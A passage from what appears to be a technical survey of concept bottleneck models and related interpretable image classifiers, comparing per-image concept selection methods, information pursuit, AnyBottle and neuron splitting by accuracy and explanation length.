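The table shows their results with CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. The last column is the average share of the vocabulary that is on, multiplied by the vocabulary's size.

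| Dataset | Vocabulary | Accuracy without switches | Accuracy with switches | Concepts on per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 94.45% | 95.30% | about 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 79.00% | 80.50% | about 28 |
| CUB | 211 | 75.10% | 79.50% | about 28 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 2,202 | 54.40% | 52.58% | about 176 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 77.90% | 79.30% | about 314 |

The shares of concepts switched on for each image are small, at 7% for ImageNet, but with a large vocabulary that is still more than 300 phrases, too many to expect anyone to read for a single photograph.

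Accuracy rose on four of the five datasets even though the model discarded most of its concept scores. One likely reason is that the model computes the switches from the full embedding using separate weights, so the pattern of switches may itself contain information about the class.

These figures don't show that using concepts preserves accuracy, because most of the black boxes use different encoders from the concept model. The black box for CUB, for example, is a ResNet-18 with 76.70% accuracy, which the concept model beats using CLIP's larger encoder. Both models use the same encoder, CLIP's ResNet-50, only on the two CIFAR datasets. There, the concept model was less accurate than the black box, with 86.50% compared with 88.80% on CIFAR-10 and 67.60% compared with 70.10% on CIFAR-100.

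The method also depends on how accurately CLIP scores the similarity between each concept and the image. A switch can remove a concept that CLIP wrongly scores high, but it can't restore one that CLIP wrongly scores zero, because multiplying zero by 1 still gives zero.

Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, reused the design to tell photographs from AI-generated images. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 when a detector ranks every generated image above every real one. On an older benchmark, the concept model and a linear detector built on the same CLIP model both scored 0.96. On newer, more realistic images, the concept model scored 0.85 or 0.88, depending on the vocabulary, while the linear detector scored 0.92.

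However, the highest-ranked concepts changed with the random seed, so Willi and colleagues interpret families of related concepts rather than individual terms. They also found that raising β reduced the average number of active concepts from about 73 to nearly zero, but precision changed only moderately. Larger weights on the remaining concepts partly made up for the missing ones, so a shorter list did not necessarily mean a simpler decision.

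### Checking concepts on parts of the image

A whole-image score can credit an elephant with tusks that are out of view. The coarse-to-fine CBM of Panousis and colleagues addresses this by also scoring concepts on 16 separate patches of the image. It has two vocabularies:

- High-level concepts, which are the names of the classes, apply to the whole image.
- Low-level concepts, such as CUB's 312 bird attributes, apply to each patch.

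Concepts at both levels have Bernoulli switches. A low-level concept counts for a patch only if its own switch is on there and at least one high-level concept it belongs to is on for the image. For example, "tusks" can contribute only if "elephant" is on, and only in patches where the switch for "tusks" is on. The model scores every class in each patch and keeps the highest score for each class. The two levels make separate predictions but are trained together.

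Panousis and colleagues also trained ordinary linear classifiers on the same CLIP embeddings. This gives a much better reference than their earlier comparison, which used different encoders. SUN is a collection of images of 717 kinds of scene.

| Model | CUB | SUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, whole image | 81.90% | 65.80% | 79.40% |
| Coarse-to-fine, whole-image level | 79.50% | 64.00% | 77.40% |
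| Linear classifier, patches | 47.80% | 46.00% | 62.85% |
| Patch concepts without the high level | 59.62% | 42.30% | 58.20% |
| Coarse-to-fine, patch level | 73.20% | 57.10% | 78.45% |

The whole-image level loses only about two percentage points of accuracy, but its explanations are nearly uninformative. If the concepts are species names, the explanation for classifying a photograph as a bay-breasted warbler is that it resembles "bay-breasted warbler". On CUB, the model also keeps half of the names (about 100 species) on for an average photograph.

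The patch level gives more useful explanations but loses more accuracy. On CUB and SUN, it is 8.7 points less accurate than the linear classifier on whole images, and on ImageNet it is about one point less accurate. Its accuracy also comes partly from the whole image. Linking the patches to the high-level switches, which depend on the whole image, raised accuracy on CUB from 59.62% to 73.20%.

Panousis and colleagues then compared the active attributes with CUB's original human labels, which differ from photograph to photograph. They used the Jaccard index, the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It was 17.6% for the coarse-to-fine model and 9.5% for their earlier model. Measured against the attributes of the species, it rose to 32.5%. The selected attributes therefore seem to describe the species better than the individual bird, whereas an instance-specific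 explanation should describe the individual better. However, the labels are noisy, and the index also depends on the length of the lists.

Accuracy is a poor guide to how well the concepts are selected. When Panousis and colleagues varied the number of patches from 4 to 256, patch-level accuracy on CUB stayed between 72.0% and 73.7%, while the index for species attributes ranged from 27.2% to 32.5%. Some concepts in the ImageNet vocabulary, such as "good companion dog" and "few major health concerns" for the Sussex spaniel, aren't visible in any patch.

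### Rewriting an embedding as a sum of words

The gates above need training for each classification task. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by rewriting each CLIP embedding as a sum of a few word directions. Its vocabulary is the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in a large collection of image captions, with near-duplicates removed.

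CLIP places images and texts in different regions of its space, so they first subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average concept embedding from the words. They then rescale every vector to length 1. For an image with the resulting embedding z, and a matrix C whose columns are the word directions, they look for the weights w that minimise

‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ Σⱼ wⱼ, with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

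The first term measures how far the sum of words is from the embedding. The second pushes most weights to zero, and a larger λ gives a shorter list. Typical settings leave 5 to 20 words. Bhalla and colleagues rule out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. In their tests, allowing negative weights made the approximation slightly closer but the words less relevant to human captions.

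The method assumes that CLIP represents a combination of things roughly as the sum of their embeddings. The researchers tested this by placing two ImageNet pictures on one blank canvas and approximating the canvas's embedding with a weighted sum of the two pictures' embeddings. The best weights were nearly equal, averaging 0.48 and 0.45, but the cosine similarity between the approximated and actual embeddings was 0.76, so the assumption is only a reasonable approximation.

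Some of the resulting words are informative. "Lilac flowers" was prominent for monarch butterflies, and Bhalla and colleagues found purple flowers in nearly half of the butterfly photographs they checked. Other words reflect CLIP's associations rather than what is in the picture. "Doll" was the seventh most common concept for kimonos, although every photograph in that class showed a real person.

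To measure the cost in accuracy, Bhalla and colleagues converted the words back into an embedding and used it for zero-shot classification. This picks the class whose description, such as "a photo of a dog", has the most similar embedding, without any training on the task. With 20 to 35 words per image, they found the following accuracies:

| Dataset | Original CLIP embedding | Rebuilt from words |
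|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 | 90% | 86% |
| SUN397 | 67% | 66% |
| STL10 | 96% | 96% |
| VOC 2007 | 92% | 83% |

With 512 words, accuracy on ImageNet was 55.2%, the same as with the original embedding. But the embedding is 512 numbers long, so the list of words is no shorter than what it replaces.

Linear classifiers trained on the rebuilt embeddings scored 95% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97% for the original embeddings. But they scored 95% whether each image had three words or 117, so this test is of little use for judging what the additional words contribute.

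Rebuilt embeddings can preserve accuracy on these tasks without closely matching the originals. They often had no higher cosine similarity to the originals than embeddings rebuilt from a random vocabulary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the words omit properties without semantic content, such as camera orientation and lighting. A classifier that depends on those properties might lose more accuracy.

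Words missing from the vocabulary also cause errors. Many ImageNet classes are species that are hard to describe in one or two words, such as the red-breasted merganser. Adding the class names to the vocabulary raised accuracy considerably, but it also brings back explanations that just name the class.

### A learned threshold for concepts found in the black box

Schrodi and colleagues' Unsupervised CBM finds its concepts by factorising the black box's embeddings, without using a vocabulary of words. It does this with CRAFT, the non-negative method that produced the parts of the chain saw. In one test, removing the saw blade from a photograph cut its similarity to the matching concept by about half.

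In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to name the concepts. Many of the descriptions were poor, especially for abstract concepts, so they had to review the names and rewrite some by hand.

For an image x, the model computes a normalised cosine similarity sⱼ(x) for each concept j. The gate then subtracts a learned offset oⱼ, which can't be negative, and replaces any negative result with zero:

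πⱼ(x) = max(0, sⱼ(x) − oⱼ).

A linear layer with weights W and a constant b for each class turns the gated scores into class scores. Training minimises

Σᵢ [class error of Wπ(xᵢ) + b on image i + λ_π R(π(xᵢ))] + λ_w R(W).

The penalty R is almost entirely the sum of absolute values, plus a small term for overall size. It shortens the list of concepts for each image when applied to the gated scores, and the list for each class when applied to the weights. Schrodi and colleagues would prefer to penalise the number of active concepts directly, but a count has no gradient they could use for training.

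The following invented example has three concepts and two photographs of a bay-breasted warbler. The bird's belly is visible in photograph A and hidden in photograph B.

| | Belly pattern | Back pattern | Grey legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned offset | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Weight for the bay-breasted warbler | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Weight for a similar species | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Photograph A, similarity | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
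| Photograph A, after the gate | 0.40 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Photograph B, similarity | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Photograph B, after the gate | 0 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

For photograph A, the warbler scores 5 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.05 = 2.10 and the similar species scores 3 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.05 = 1.40. For photograph B, the warbler scores 4 × 0.40 + 2 × 0.25 = 2.10 and the similar species scores 2 × 0.40 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.80. The model identifies the warbler both times, mainly by its belly in A and its back in B. Without the gate, all three concepts would contribute to both predictions.

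The offsets are the same for every image, so the list changes only when the similarities change. This makes the gate easier to understand than a Bernoulli switch, which can turn a concept off even when its similarity is high. But a belly pattern can get a zero because the bird lacks it or because a branch hides it, and the explanation doesn't show which.

Schrodi and colleagues found that their models tended to rely too heavily on a single concept, so they added concept dropout, which gives each gated score a 20% chance of being set to zero during training. If dropout zeroes the belly pattern's score for photograph A, only the legs count, and the similar species scores higher, 0.20 to 0.10 (ignoring the rescaling that usually accompanies dropout). Such errors push the model to spread its weight over several concepts.

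### How much accuracy the gate costs

Schrodi and colleagues also trained a version without the gate or dropout, which lets us split the loss in accuracy into two parts. The drop from the black box to this version comes from predicting from concepts at all, and the further drop to the full method comes from the gate and dropout.

| | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 80.90% | 76.70% | 53.69% |
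| Concepts without gate and dropout | 79.60% | 74.64% | 51.90% |
| Full method | 79.03% | 74.58% | 50.86% |
| Loss from the concepts (points) | 1.30 | 2.06 | 1.79 |
| Loss from gate and dropout (points) | 0.57 | 0.06 | 1.04 |
| Concepts used per image | 21.0 of 3,000 | 80.8 of 200 | 51.4 of 1,825 |

By this division, the concepts account for most of the loss in accuracy, from 63% of it on Places365 to 97% on CUB. The gate lowers accuracy very little on CUB, but it also leaves 40% of the vocabulary, or 81 concepts, switched on. This makes the small loss less impressive, because an explanation with that many concepts is hard to read.

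Using concepts may reduce accuracy for different reasons on different datasets. For CUB, the black box is a ResNet-18, whose embedding has 512 numbers, so 200 concept scores can't preserve all of it. For ImageNet, 3,000 scores replace the 2,048 numbers of a ResNet-50 embedding and could in principle preserve nearly all of it. Some of the loss there may come from the penalty on the weights, which this version still has. Schrodi and colleagues found that accuracy rises with the size of the vocabulary, which is consistent with the explanation for CUB.

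It is also uncertain exactly how much of the accuracy loss comes from the concepts and how much from selection. In the 2025 version, the model without selection reaches 79.80% on ImageNet, 75.15% on CUB and 52.41% on Places365, while the same threshold gate stays close to its earlier accuracy. The accuracy loss from selection therefore rises to 0.73, 0.54 and 1.55 points. The concepts still account for most of the total loss on ImageNet and CUB, but selection now accounts for slightly more than half on Places365.

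Schrodi and colleagues also compared the threshold with other gates in that version. The JumpReLU gate passes on the full similarity if it exceeds the offset, whereas the original gate reduces every score it lets through. The TopK gate subtracts the offsets and keeps only the k highest scores. They also tested the Bernoulli switches of 2023 on their own concepts. The table gives accuracy, with the share of concepts in use in brackets.

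| Gate | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 79.07% (1.59%) | 74.61% (30.5%) | 50.86% (8.90%) |
| JumpReLU | 79.49% (1.43%) | 74.57% (31.15%) | 51.24% (9.11%) |
| TopK | 79.32% (1.40%) | 74.96% (32.1%) | 51.20% (8.88%) |
| Bernoulli switches | 77.42% (66.52%) | 74.93% (100%) | 50.91% (49.28%) |

The three newer gates have similar accuracies. Schrodi and colleagues favour TopK because k sets the number of concepts directly, whereas the other gates require balancing several settings. The disadvantage is that TopK allows plain and cluttered images the same number of concepts, which is 42 on ImageNet.

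The Bernoulli switches were much worse at selecting concepts and turned none off on CUB. In the original experiments, they left only 13% to 21% of the concepts on for the same birds. Schrodi and colleagues ran the competing method themselves, with different encoders and concepts, so better tuning might have helped. Still, the result suggests that how many concepts the switches turn off depends on the experimental setup.

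The figure of 21 concepts per ImageNet photograph also needs some caution. In the 2025 results, the original threshold uses 1.59% of the vocabulary, or about 48 concepts, at nearly the same accuracy. On Places365, the share used with that threshold rose from 2.8% to 8.9%. The later version counts a concept if it passes the gate and has a non-zero weight for at least one class, so its count is closer to the number of concepts a reader would need to inspect.

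Selecting fewer concepts doesn't always give the best accuracy. VLG-CBM, which uses concepts described in words, beat all of the gated models on CUB (75.44%, using 99% of its concepts) and Places365 (51.67%, using 63%). *AnyBottle* by Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026), a newer method that also chooses concepts for each image, has an accuracy gap at least as small as Unsupervised CBM's on five of six image datasets.

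When a model uses many concepts, high accuracy is weak evidence that the concepts mean anything, because even random directions can produce an accurate classifier. Schrodi and colleagues tested this by replacing their discovered concepts with random ones and gradually lowering k. Accuracy fell quickly with the random concepts but stayed high with the discovered ones until k was much smaller. Accuracy is therefore a harder test of the concepts for a model with a strict gate than for one that uses the entire vocabulary.

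## Adding concepts one at a time until the prediction is confident

The TopK gate gives every image the same number of concepts, although some images are much easier to classify than others. Other methods vary the number with the difficulty of the image. The model adds concepts one at a time, updates the class probabilities after each one and stops when one class is probable enough. This keeps explanations short for easy images without limiting the number of concepts available for hard ones.

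### Choosing the most informative question

Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions*, treat each concept as a question about the image, such as "Is the back blue?" If Sₖ stands for the first k questions and their answers, the next question is

qₖ₊₁ = argmax over q of I(q(X); Y | Sₖ),

where X is a random image and Y is its class. I is the mutual information, which is the average amount by which the answer to q reduces uncertainty about the class. The condition Sₖ restricts the average to images that share all the answers so far.

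An invented example with four equally likely birds shows how the order of the concepts depends on the answers. One bit is the information gained from an answer that halves the remaining possibilities.

| Question | Birds with answer "yes" | Information at the start | After "yes" to hooked bill | After "no" to hooked bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hooked bill? | Albatross, gull | 1 bit | – | – |
| Large? | Albatross, gull | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
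| Dark back? | Albatross | 0.81 bits | 1 bit | 0 |
| Striped wings? | Warbler | 0.81 bits | 0 | 1 bit |

The questions about the bill and the size are equally informative at the start. If the model asks about the bill first, asking about the size adds nothing, because the two birds with a "yes" for the bill are also the two large ones. After a "yes", the model must ask about the colour of the back to separate the albatross from the gull, and after a "no", about the wing pattern to separate the warbler from the fourth bird, a wren. Two questions are always enough, but the second depends on the answer to the first.

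In a real example from the CUB birds, the first question was about bill shape. The ten most probable species were all similar-looking seabirds. After 14 of the 312 possible questions, the model gave the correct species, the Laysan albatross, a probability above 99%.

An older version of the method estimated mutual information from a generative model of all the answers, which took 47 seconds per question on pictures of handwritten digits. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the generative model with two networks, a querier and a classifier, which reduced the time to 0.11 seconds. The querier uses the answers so far to pick the next question, and the classifier computes class probabilities from those answers and the new one. The two networks are trained together to minimise the classifier's error after the new answer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that a querier that is optimal for this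 objective always picks the question with the highest mutual information.

The querier's choices depend only on answers already in the explanation, since it never receives the image. Its choices therefore can't add information about the class, as those of the Bernoulli switches can.

### What early stopping costs

Chattopadhyay and colleagues use two stopping rules. One stops when the probability of the most likely class reaches a threshold such as 99%. The other, which they use for the datasets below, stops when a further answer barely changes the uncertainty about the class.

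| | CUB | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible questions | 312 attributes | 49 patches | 49 patches |
| Average number used | 18.8 | 9.8 | 12.8 |
| Accuracy with early stopping | 75.2% | 93.6% | 75.2% |
| Accuracy with all answers | 76.3% | 94.6% | 78.8% |
| Black box on the whole image | 82.7% | 95.5% | 79.8% |

On the bird dataset, early stopping lowers accuracy by 1.1 percentage points, and replacing the image with answers about attributes lowers it by another 6.4. A black-box model that Chattopadhyay and colleagues trained on all 312 answers also reached only 76.3%. The larger loss therefore comes from information the answers leave out, and asking the questions in a better order couldn't recover it.

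On CIFAR-100, early stopping accounts for 3.6 of the 4.6 points of accuracy lost. However, each "question" there reveals the pixels of a small patch. For one photograph of a dog, a patch showing the snout initially made "cat" the most probable class, and a later patch showing the left ear increased the probability of "dog" to above 99%. Such a sequence shows where the evidence is, but the model doesn't name the snout or the ear.

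The method needs a list of questions that people can understand and whose answers determine the class. For birds, Chattopadhyay and colleagues took the questions from CUB's attributes. *Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Multimodal Models for Interpretable Predictions* (2023) instead generates the questions with the language model GPT-3 and answers them with CLIP.

### Wrong answers in short explanations

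An explanation with four or five answers depends heavily on each of them. Nahiduzzaman, Korevaar and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Information Pursuit for Interpretable and Reliable Medical Image Analysis*, give the example of abnormal lymph nodes in bowel cancer. This finding is informative on average, so the querier learns to select it early. If a patient's scan doesn't show the lymph nodes, the concept predictor still outputs yes or no, and the classifier uses that answer like any other. They tried skipping uncertain concepts and, alternatively, giving the querier an uncertainty estimate for every concept. With the second approach, the image influences the choice of questions through the uncertainty estimates as well as the answers.

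A later paper from the same group, *ReCAP* (Nahiduzzaman, Bab-Hadiashar and colleagues, 2026), found that 27.1% of the strongest earlier method's correct diagnoses across five medical datasets relied on at least one wrong answer. Both uncertainty-aware methods were less reliable on average than the older generative version. The group's new method, also called ReCAP, reduced the share to 9.6% and used fewer than half as many concepts.

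One of their examples is a melanoma that both methods diagnose correctly:

- Variational Information Pursuit used five answers: blue-whitish veil, irregular streaks and regression structures present, regular streaks absent, atypical pigment network present. Two of them were wrong.
- ReCAP used three: blue-whitish veil present, regular dots and globules absent, atypical pigment network present. All were correct.

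ReCAP lets the concept predictor abstain when it is uncertain. It then looks for the question expected to separate the most pairs of cases with different diagnoses, weighted by their probability. This criterion can reward findings that are informative only in combination, which mutual information may rank too low because each one is useless alone. Finally, ReCAP deletes answers whose removal leaves the diagnosis unchanged.

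ReCAP decides when to stop adding concepts using the quantity 1 − Σ p(y)², where p(y) is the current probability of class y. It is 0.5 when two diagnoses each have a probability of 50%, and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. If the probabilities are exact, its average when ReCAP stops is an upper limit on the error rate. A trained classifier only approximates the probabilities, so the guarantee is weaker in practice.

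### One order of concepts for several budgets

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, put the concepts in a single order before training and use it for every image. At each step, they add the concept c with the highest value of

I(c; y) − (1/|S|) Σ I(c; c′),

where y is the class, S is the set of concepts already in the list and the sum runs over the concepts c′ in S. The first term is the concept's relevance and the second its redundancy. In their example, "red breast" and "red chest" are both relevant for recognising a robin, but once one is in the list, the other repeats it and a concept such as beak shape comes next.

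The model has a separate linear head for each of several budgets, such as the first 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Chen and colleagues train the encoder and all heads together to minimize the sum of the heads' classification errors and the error on the concept labels. Every head uses the earliest concepts, so training pushes hardest to make those useful. The table shows accuracy on the CUB birds, on LAD (a collection of images with attribute labels) and on CelebA, where the task is to predict whether annotators labelled a face "attractive".

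| Number of concepts | CUB | LAD | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.94% | 7.76% | 79.40% |
| 16 | 63.24% | 14.64% | 79.50% |
| 32 | 71.80% | 35.40% | 79.52% |
| 64 | 73.21% | 67.34% | – |
| All (112, 256 and 40) | 73.20% | 97.89% | 79.58% |

On CUB, the bird dataset, 32 concepts are nearly as good as 112. LAD needs many more, reaching 94.62% with 128. Order matters a lot when the list is short. With eight bird concepts, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was about 34% in the computed order and about 3% in a random one. Using one model for several concept budgets lowers accuracy slightly, since a model that Chen and colleagues trained only for 16 concepts reached 65.84% on CUB.

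The CelebA column is weak evidence. Chen and colleagues describe the concepts as the attributes other than "attractive", but their ranking of 40 concepts begins with "attractive" itself. If the model used this list, its first concept was the label it had to predict, so the flat accuracy after eight concepts shows little about compression.

The ranking for the birds also probably gives some attributes the wrong names. A concept's mutual information with the class can't exceed the concept's own entropy, which is at most 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2), when half of the images have the concept. "Spatulate bill" has a relevance of 0.676, so at least 41% of the photographs would have to show a bird with a spoon-shaped bill, which is implausible for CUB. Wrong names wouldn't reduce accuracy, but any explanation that used them would be wrong.

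Chen and colleagues compare their model only with other CBMs, so their table shows how much accuracy is lost by shortening the lists, but not how much is lost by using concepts instead of a black box. Once a user has chosen how many concepts to use, every image also gets the same ones. Wang and Paschke (2026), in *Concept Flow Models*, narrow the choice of class step by step with a decision tree that has a small set of concepts at each branching point. They report the same accuracy as ordinary CBMs, but each class has one path through the tree, so the concepts vary by class and are the same for every image within a class.

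### How AnyBottle builds its list

AnyBottle, the method of Stammer and colleagues, also puts its concepts in one order, but it stops at a different point for each image. It starts from a frozen encoder, a variant of CLIP that produces an embedding for each patch of the image. The black box is a small two-layer neural network trained on the encoder's output. The candidate concepts come from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 directions. Stammer and colleagues first train the autoencoder on general images, then fine-tune it for each task so that the black box gives similar outputs for the original and the rebuilt embeddings. A concept's score for an image is its highest score in any patch.

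The method then builds a list of concepts in rounds:

1. It approximates the black box's class scores on the training images with a weighted sum of the concepts already in the list, plus a constant, using least squares. The part that the sum fails to reproduce is the residual R.
2. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and finds patches that influence the black box's prediction but not the concept model's.
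3. It makes a shortlist of up to 30 concepts that are strong in these overlooked patches on at least three images.
4. It adds the concept on the shortlist with the highest value of sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / (‖cⱼ‖ + ε) and retrains the linear concept model.

cⱼ lists the scores of concept j on all training images, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For example, suppose there are four images and one class, and the residuals are 2, 1, −1 and −2.

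| Candidate | Scores on the four images | cⱼᵀR | ‖cⱼ‖ | sⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | 1.41 | 2.12 |
| B | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| C | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The method picks candidate A because it is present on both images where the current sum is too low. B has a larger product only because its scores are larger, and dividing by the length of its score vector corrects for this. C is equally strong on every image, so it adds nothing to the constant from step 1, which already accounts for the average.

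On Imagenette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes, the eleventh round added the concept of a toothed chain, which helped with chainsaws, and the fifteenth added small spheres, which helped with golf balls. The rounds end when the concept model's validation accuracy is within 0.1 points of the black box's, when progress stops, or when no suitable candidate remains.

For four of the six image datasets, a simpler rule starts the list by picking one concept per class. The flower dataset has 102 classes, so up to 102 of the 166 concepts in its final list may come from this rule rather than from the search for overlooked patches.

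Stammer and colleagues name the concepts last, using an automated agent that generates and edits images to test what activates each one. Running the agent on all 8,192 candidates would take too much computation. The names still need checking. For example, the agent called one Imagenette concept a fuel nozzle or fuel filler, although several of the images that activate it most strongly seem to show a chainsaw handle.

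### A head that can stop after any concept

An ordinary linear head is trained with all the concepts present and may perform badly if some are missing. Stammer and colleagues therefore train the final head with nested dropout. At each training step, they draw a random number l, keep the first l concepts in the list, set the rest to zero and train the head to predict the true class. The head learns to make the best prediction it can from a list of any length.

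For a new image, the model adds concepts in the fixed order and stops when the probability of one class exceeds a threshold. It leaves out concepts that are too weak in the image, so two photographs can have different explanations even if the model stops at the same place in the list. Unlike in Variational Information Pursuit, the next concept in the list never depends on the earlier ones.

For a photograph of a gorilla, the prediction needed only two concepts to pass 90% confidence, and for a boxer dog it needed three. For a polar bear, it needed five concepts to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. Stammer and colleagues picked these examples from correctly classified images to illustrate easy and hard cases, so the examples can't show how often stopping early leads to a mistake.

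When every image in a test set gets the same number of concepts, the first 27 or fewer give 90% of the full list's accuracy on Imagenette, Dogs-10 (ten breeds) and Mixed-20 (ten animals and ten machines). That is a substantial loss, since a model with 95% accuracy would fall to 85.5%. Retaining 98% takes only a few more concepts.

The paper reports no test-set accuracy for stopping at a confidence threshold. A threshold of 90% preserves accuracy only if the model is nearly always right when it stops, and three photographs are too few to show that. The results for Variational Information Pursuit are better evidence because they include accuracy with early stopping over whole test sets.

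### AnyBottle's accuracy on six image datasets

The table compares AnyBottle with its black box when the model uses the full list of concepts. It gives the difference in balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies for the individual classes. The last column shows the difference without fine-tuning the sparse autoencoder for the task.

| Dataset | Concepts in the list | Difference from black box (points) | Without fine-tuning (points) |
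|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | −1.8 | −1.4 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| Mixed-20 | 76 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | +1.1 | −1.9 |
| ISIC-7 (skin lesions) | 447 | −2.2 | −12.4 |

On average, AnyBottle loses 0.4 points with 145 concepts. Gains partly cancel losses in this average, and the mean absolute difference is 1.0 point. The 0.4-point loss applies to the full lists, not to explanations as short as the gorilla's.

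Skin lesions are the exception, with a far longer list of concepts than the others. It takes 135 concepts to reach 90% of the full accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%. Stammer and colleagues attribute this to difficult, unbalanced classes and a weak black box. The general-purpose concepts also matched magnified skin poorly, as the 12.4-point loss without fine-tuning shows. Even after fine-tuning, the concepts include "thin dark body hairs on pale skin", which a dermatologist wouldn't use to diagnose a lesion.

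Stammer and colleagues removed the steps of the selection one after another to find out which ones matter. Consistency in the table measures the similarity among the image patches that most strongly activate a concept. The last column averages their results for the other five datasets.

| Selection method | Concepts | Consistency | Difference from black box (points) | Difference without skin lesions (points) |
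|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 145.0 | 0.362 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Without prefiltering the candidates | 165.7 | 0.345 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| Also without the search for overlooked patches | 190.5 | 0.314 | −1.3 | −0.3 |
| Random choice of concepts | 231.3 | 0.272 | −2.1 | −0.1 |

Each step seems to preserve some accuracy over all six datasets, but almost all of that effect comes from the skin lesions, where choosing concepts at random loses 11.7 points. On the other five, random concepts from the same sparse autoencoder are about as accurate as the selected ones, but the model needs 192 of them on average instead of 85. For everyday photographs, then, selection makes the list shorter and its concepts more coherent but has little effect on accuracy.

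### Comparisons with earlier models and with the black box

Stammer and colleagues also tested four earlier CBMs that need no concept labels: Label-free CBM, Unsupervised CBM, Res-CBM and DN-CBM. Res-CBM starts from a bank of words and adds learned directions where the words explain too little. DN-CBM finds 4,096 concepts with a sparse autoencoder and names them afterwards.

AnyBottle used fewer concepts than these models on all but one dataset. Its loss relative to the black box was no larger than theirs, except on skin lesions, where DN-CBM did better with about ten times as many concepts. At the level of whole images, AnyBottle's concepts were more consistent in 22 of 24 comparisons.

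The earlier models use different encoders, so Stammer and colleagues trained a separate black box of the same design for each and compared only how much accuracy each model lost relative to its black box. This is fairer than comparing accuracies but doesn't remove every difference. AnyBottle's sparse autoencoder was fine-tuned for each task, while DN-CBM's was left as released. Unsupervised CBM used an encoder trained on ImageNet, the source of four of the six datasets, so its black box was close to the maximum accuracy on those four, which left little room for differences.

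All of these losses are relative to a small network on frozen features. AnyBottle's black box and concept model both depend on what the encoder already represents, and neither can adapt the encoder to the task. A developer who wanted the highest accuracy would probably train the encoder on the dogs or the lesions too, but the comparison doesn't include such a network. Chen and colleagues found that a frozen CLIP encoder did worse on the CUB birds than encoders they had fine-tuned, and the gap may be wider for skin lesions, where the frozen features gave only a weak black box. AnyBottle's results therefore show that a list of concepts can replace a small head with little loss of accuracy, but not that it can replace the best available classifier. Because the black box guides the selection of concepts, the list may also reproduce any shortcuts the black box relies on.

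## Splitting the original network's neurons without changing its output

AnyBottle and the methods before it replace part of the black box with something simpler and then measure how much accuracy remains. Nobody knows in advance how much accuracy will be lost for a new classifier. On one view, the only safe way to lose nothing is to keep the original computation and rewrite it exactly in a more readable form. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) does this by splitting the neurons of a trained network into subunits whose values add up to the original ones. The later layers receive the same numbers as before, so the network's output, and therefore its accuracy, is unchanged.

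### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A neuron computes one number from the outputs of the previous layer. Many neurons are polysemantic, which means they respond to several unrelated concepts, and this makes networks harder to interpret. Bağcı and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to dogs, violins and oceans. A reader can't tell from a high value which of the three is in the picture. A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Concepts can share a neuron with little harm if they rarely appear together.

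An earlier method by some of the same researchers splits such neurons in convolutional networks. There the neurons are called channels, and each applies the same weights at every position in the image. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found that channel 1660 of a ResNet-50 was important for both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". To check whether the two classes share a visual concept, they measured how much each channel in the previous layer contributed to channel 1660 for each class. The cosine similarity between the two sets of contributions was 0.47, below their cut-off of 0.5, so they treated the clock and the cauliflower as separate concepts.

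They then replaced the channel with three new ones. The clock channel keeps all incoming weights except those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the cauliflower channel keeps all except those that matter mainly for clocks. This counts the shared weights twice, so the third, a residual channel, holds another copy of them, which the network subtracts. If A is the contribution of the clock weights, B that of the cauliflower weights and S that of the shared ones, the total is (A + S) + (B + S) − S = A + B + S, the same as before the split.

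Hesse and colleagues repeated this for every channel in the layer that met their criteria. For images of the first class, the first new channel averaged 114% of the original channel's value and the second averaged −9%. For images of the second class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The separation is clear, but the method needs class labels and handles only two classes at a time. Because it compares averages over whole classes, it also couldn't separate the male and female plumage of one warbler species.

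### How DUNE divides a neuron

DUNE needs no labels and allows any number of concepts per neuron. It works in five steps:

1. It runs a large collection of images through the network and records where the neuron has its highest values. In a vision transformer, these are patches of images, so one picture can appear several times.
2. For each of these patches, it multiplies every input to the neuron, qⱼ, by the neuron's weight for that input, Wⱼ. The products show how much each neuron in the previous layer contributed. DUNE rescales them to a vector of length 1, so that only the pattern matters.
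3. It groups similar patterns with a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself and leaves out ambiguous cases. Each cluster is a candidate concept, with an average pattern.
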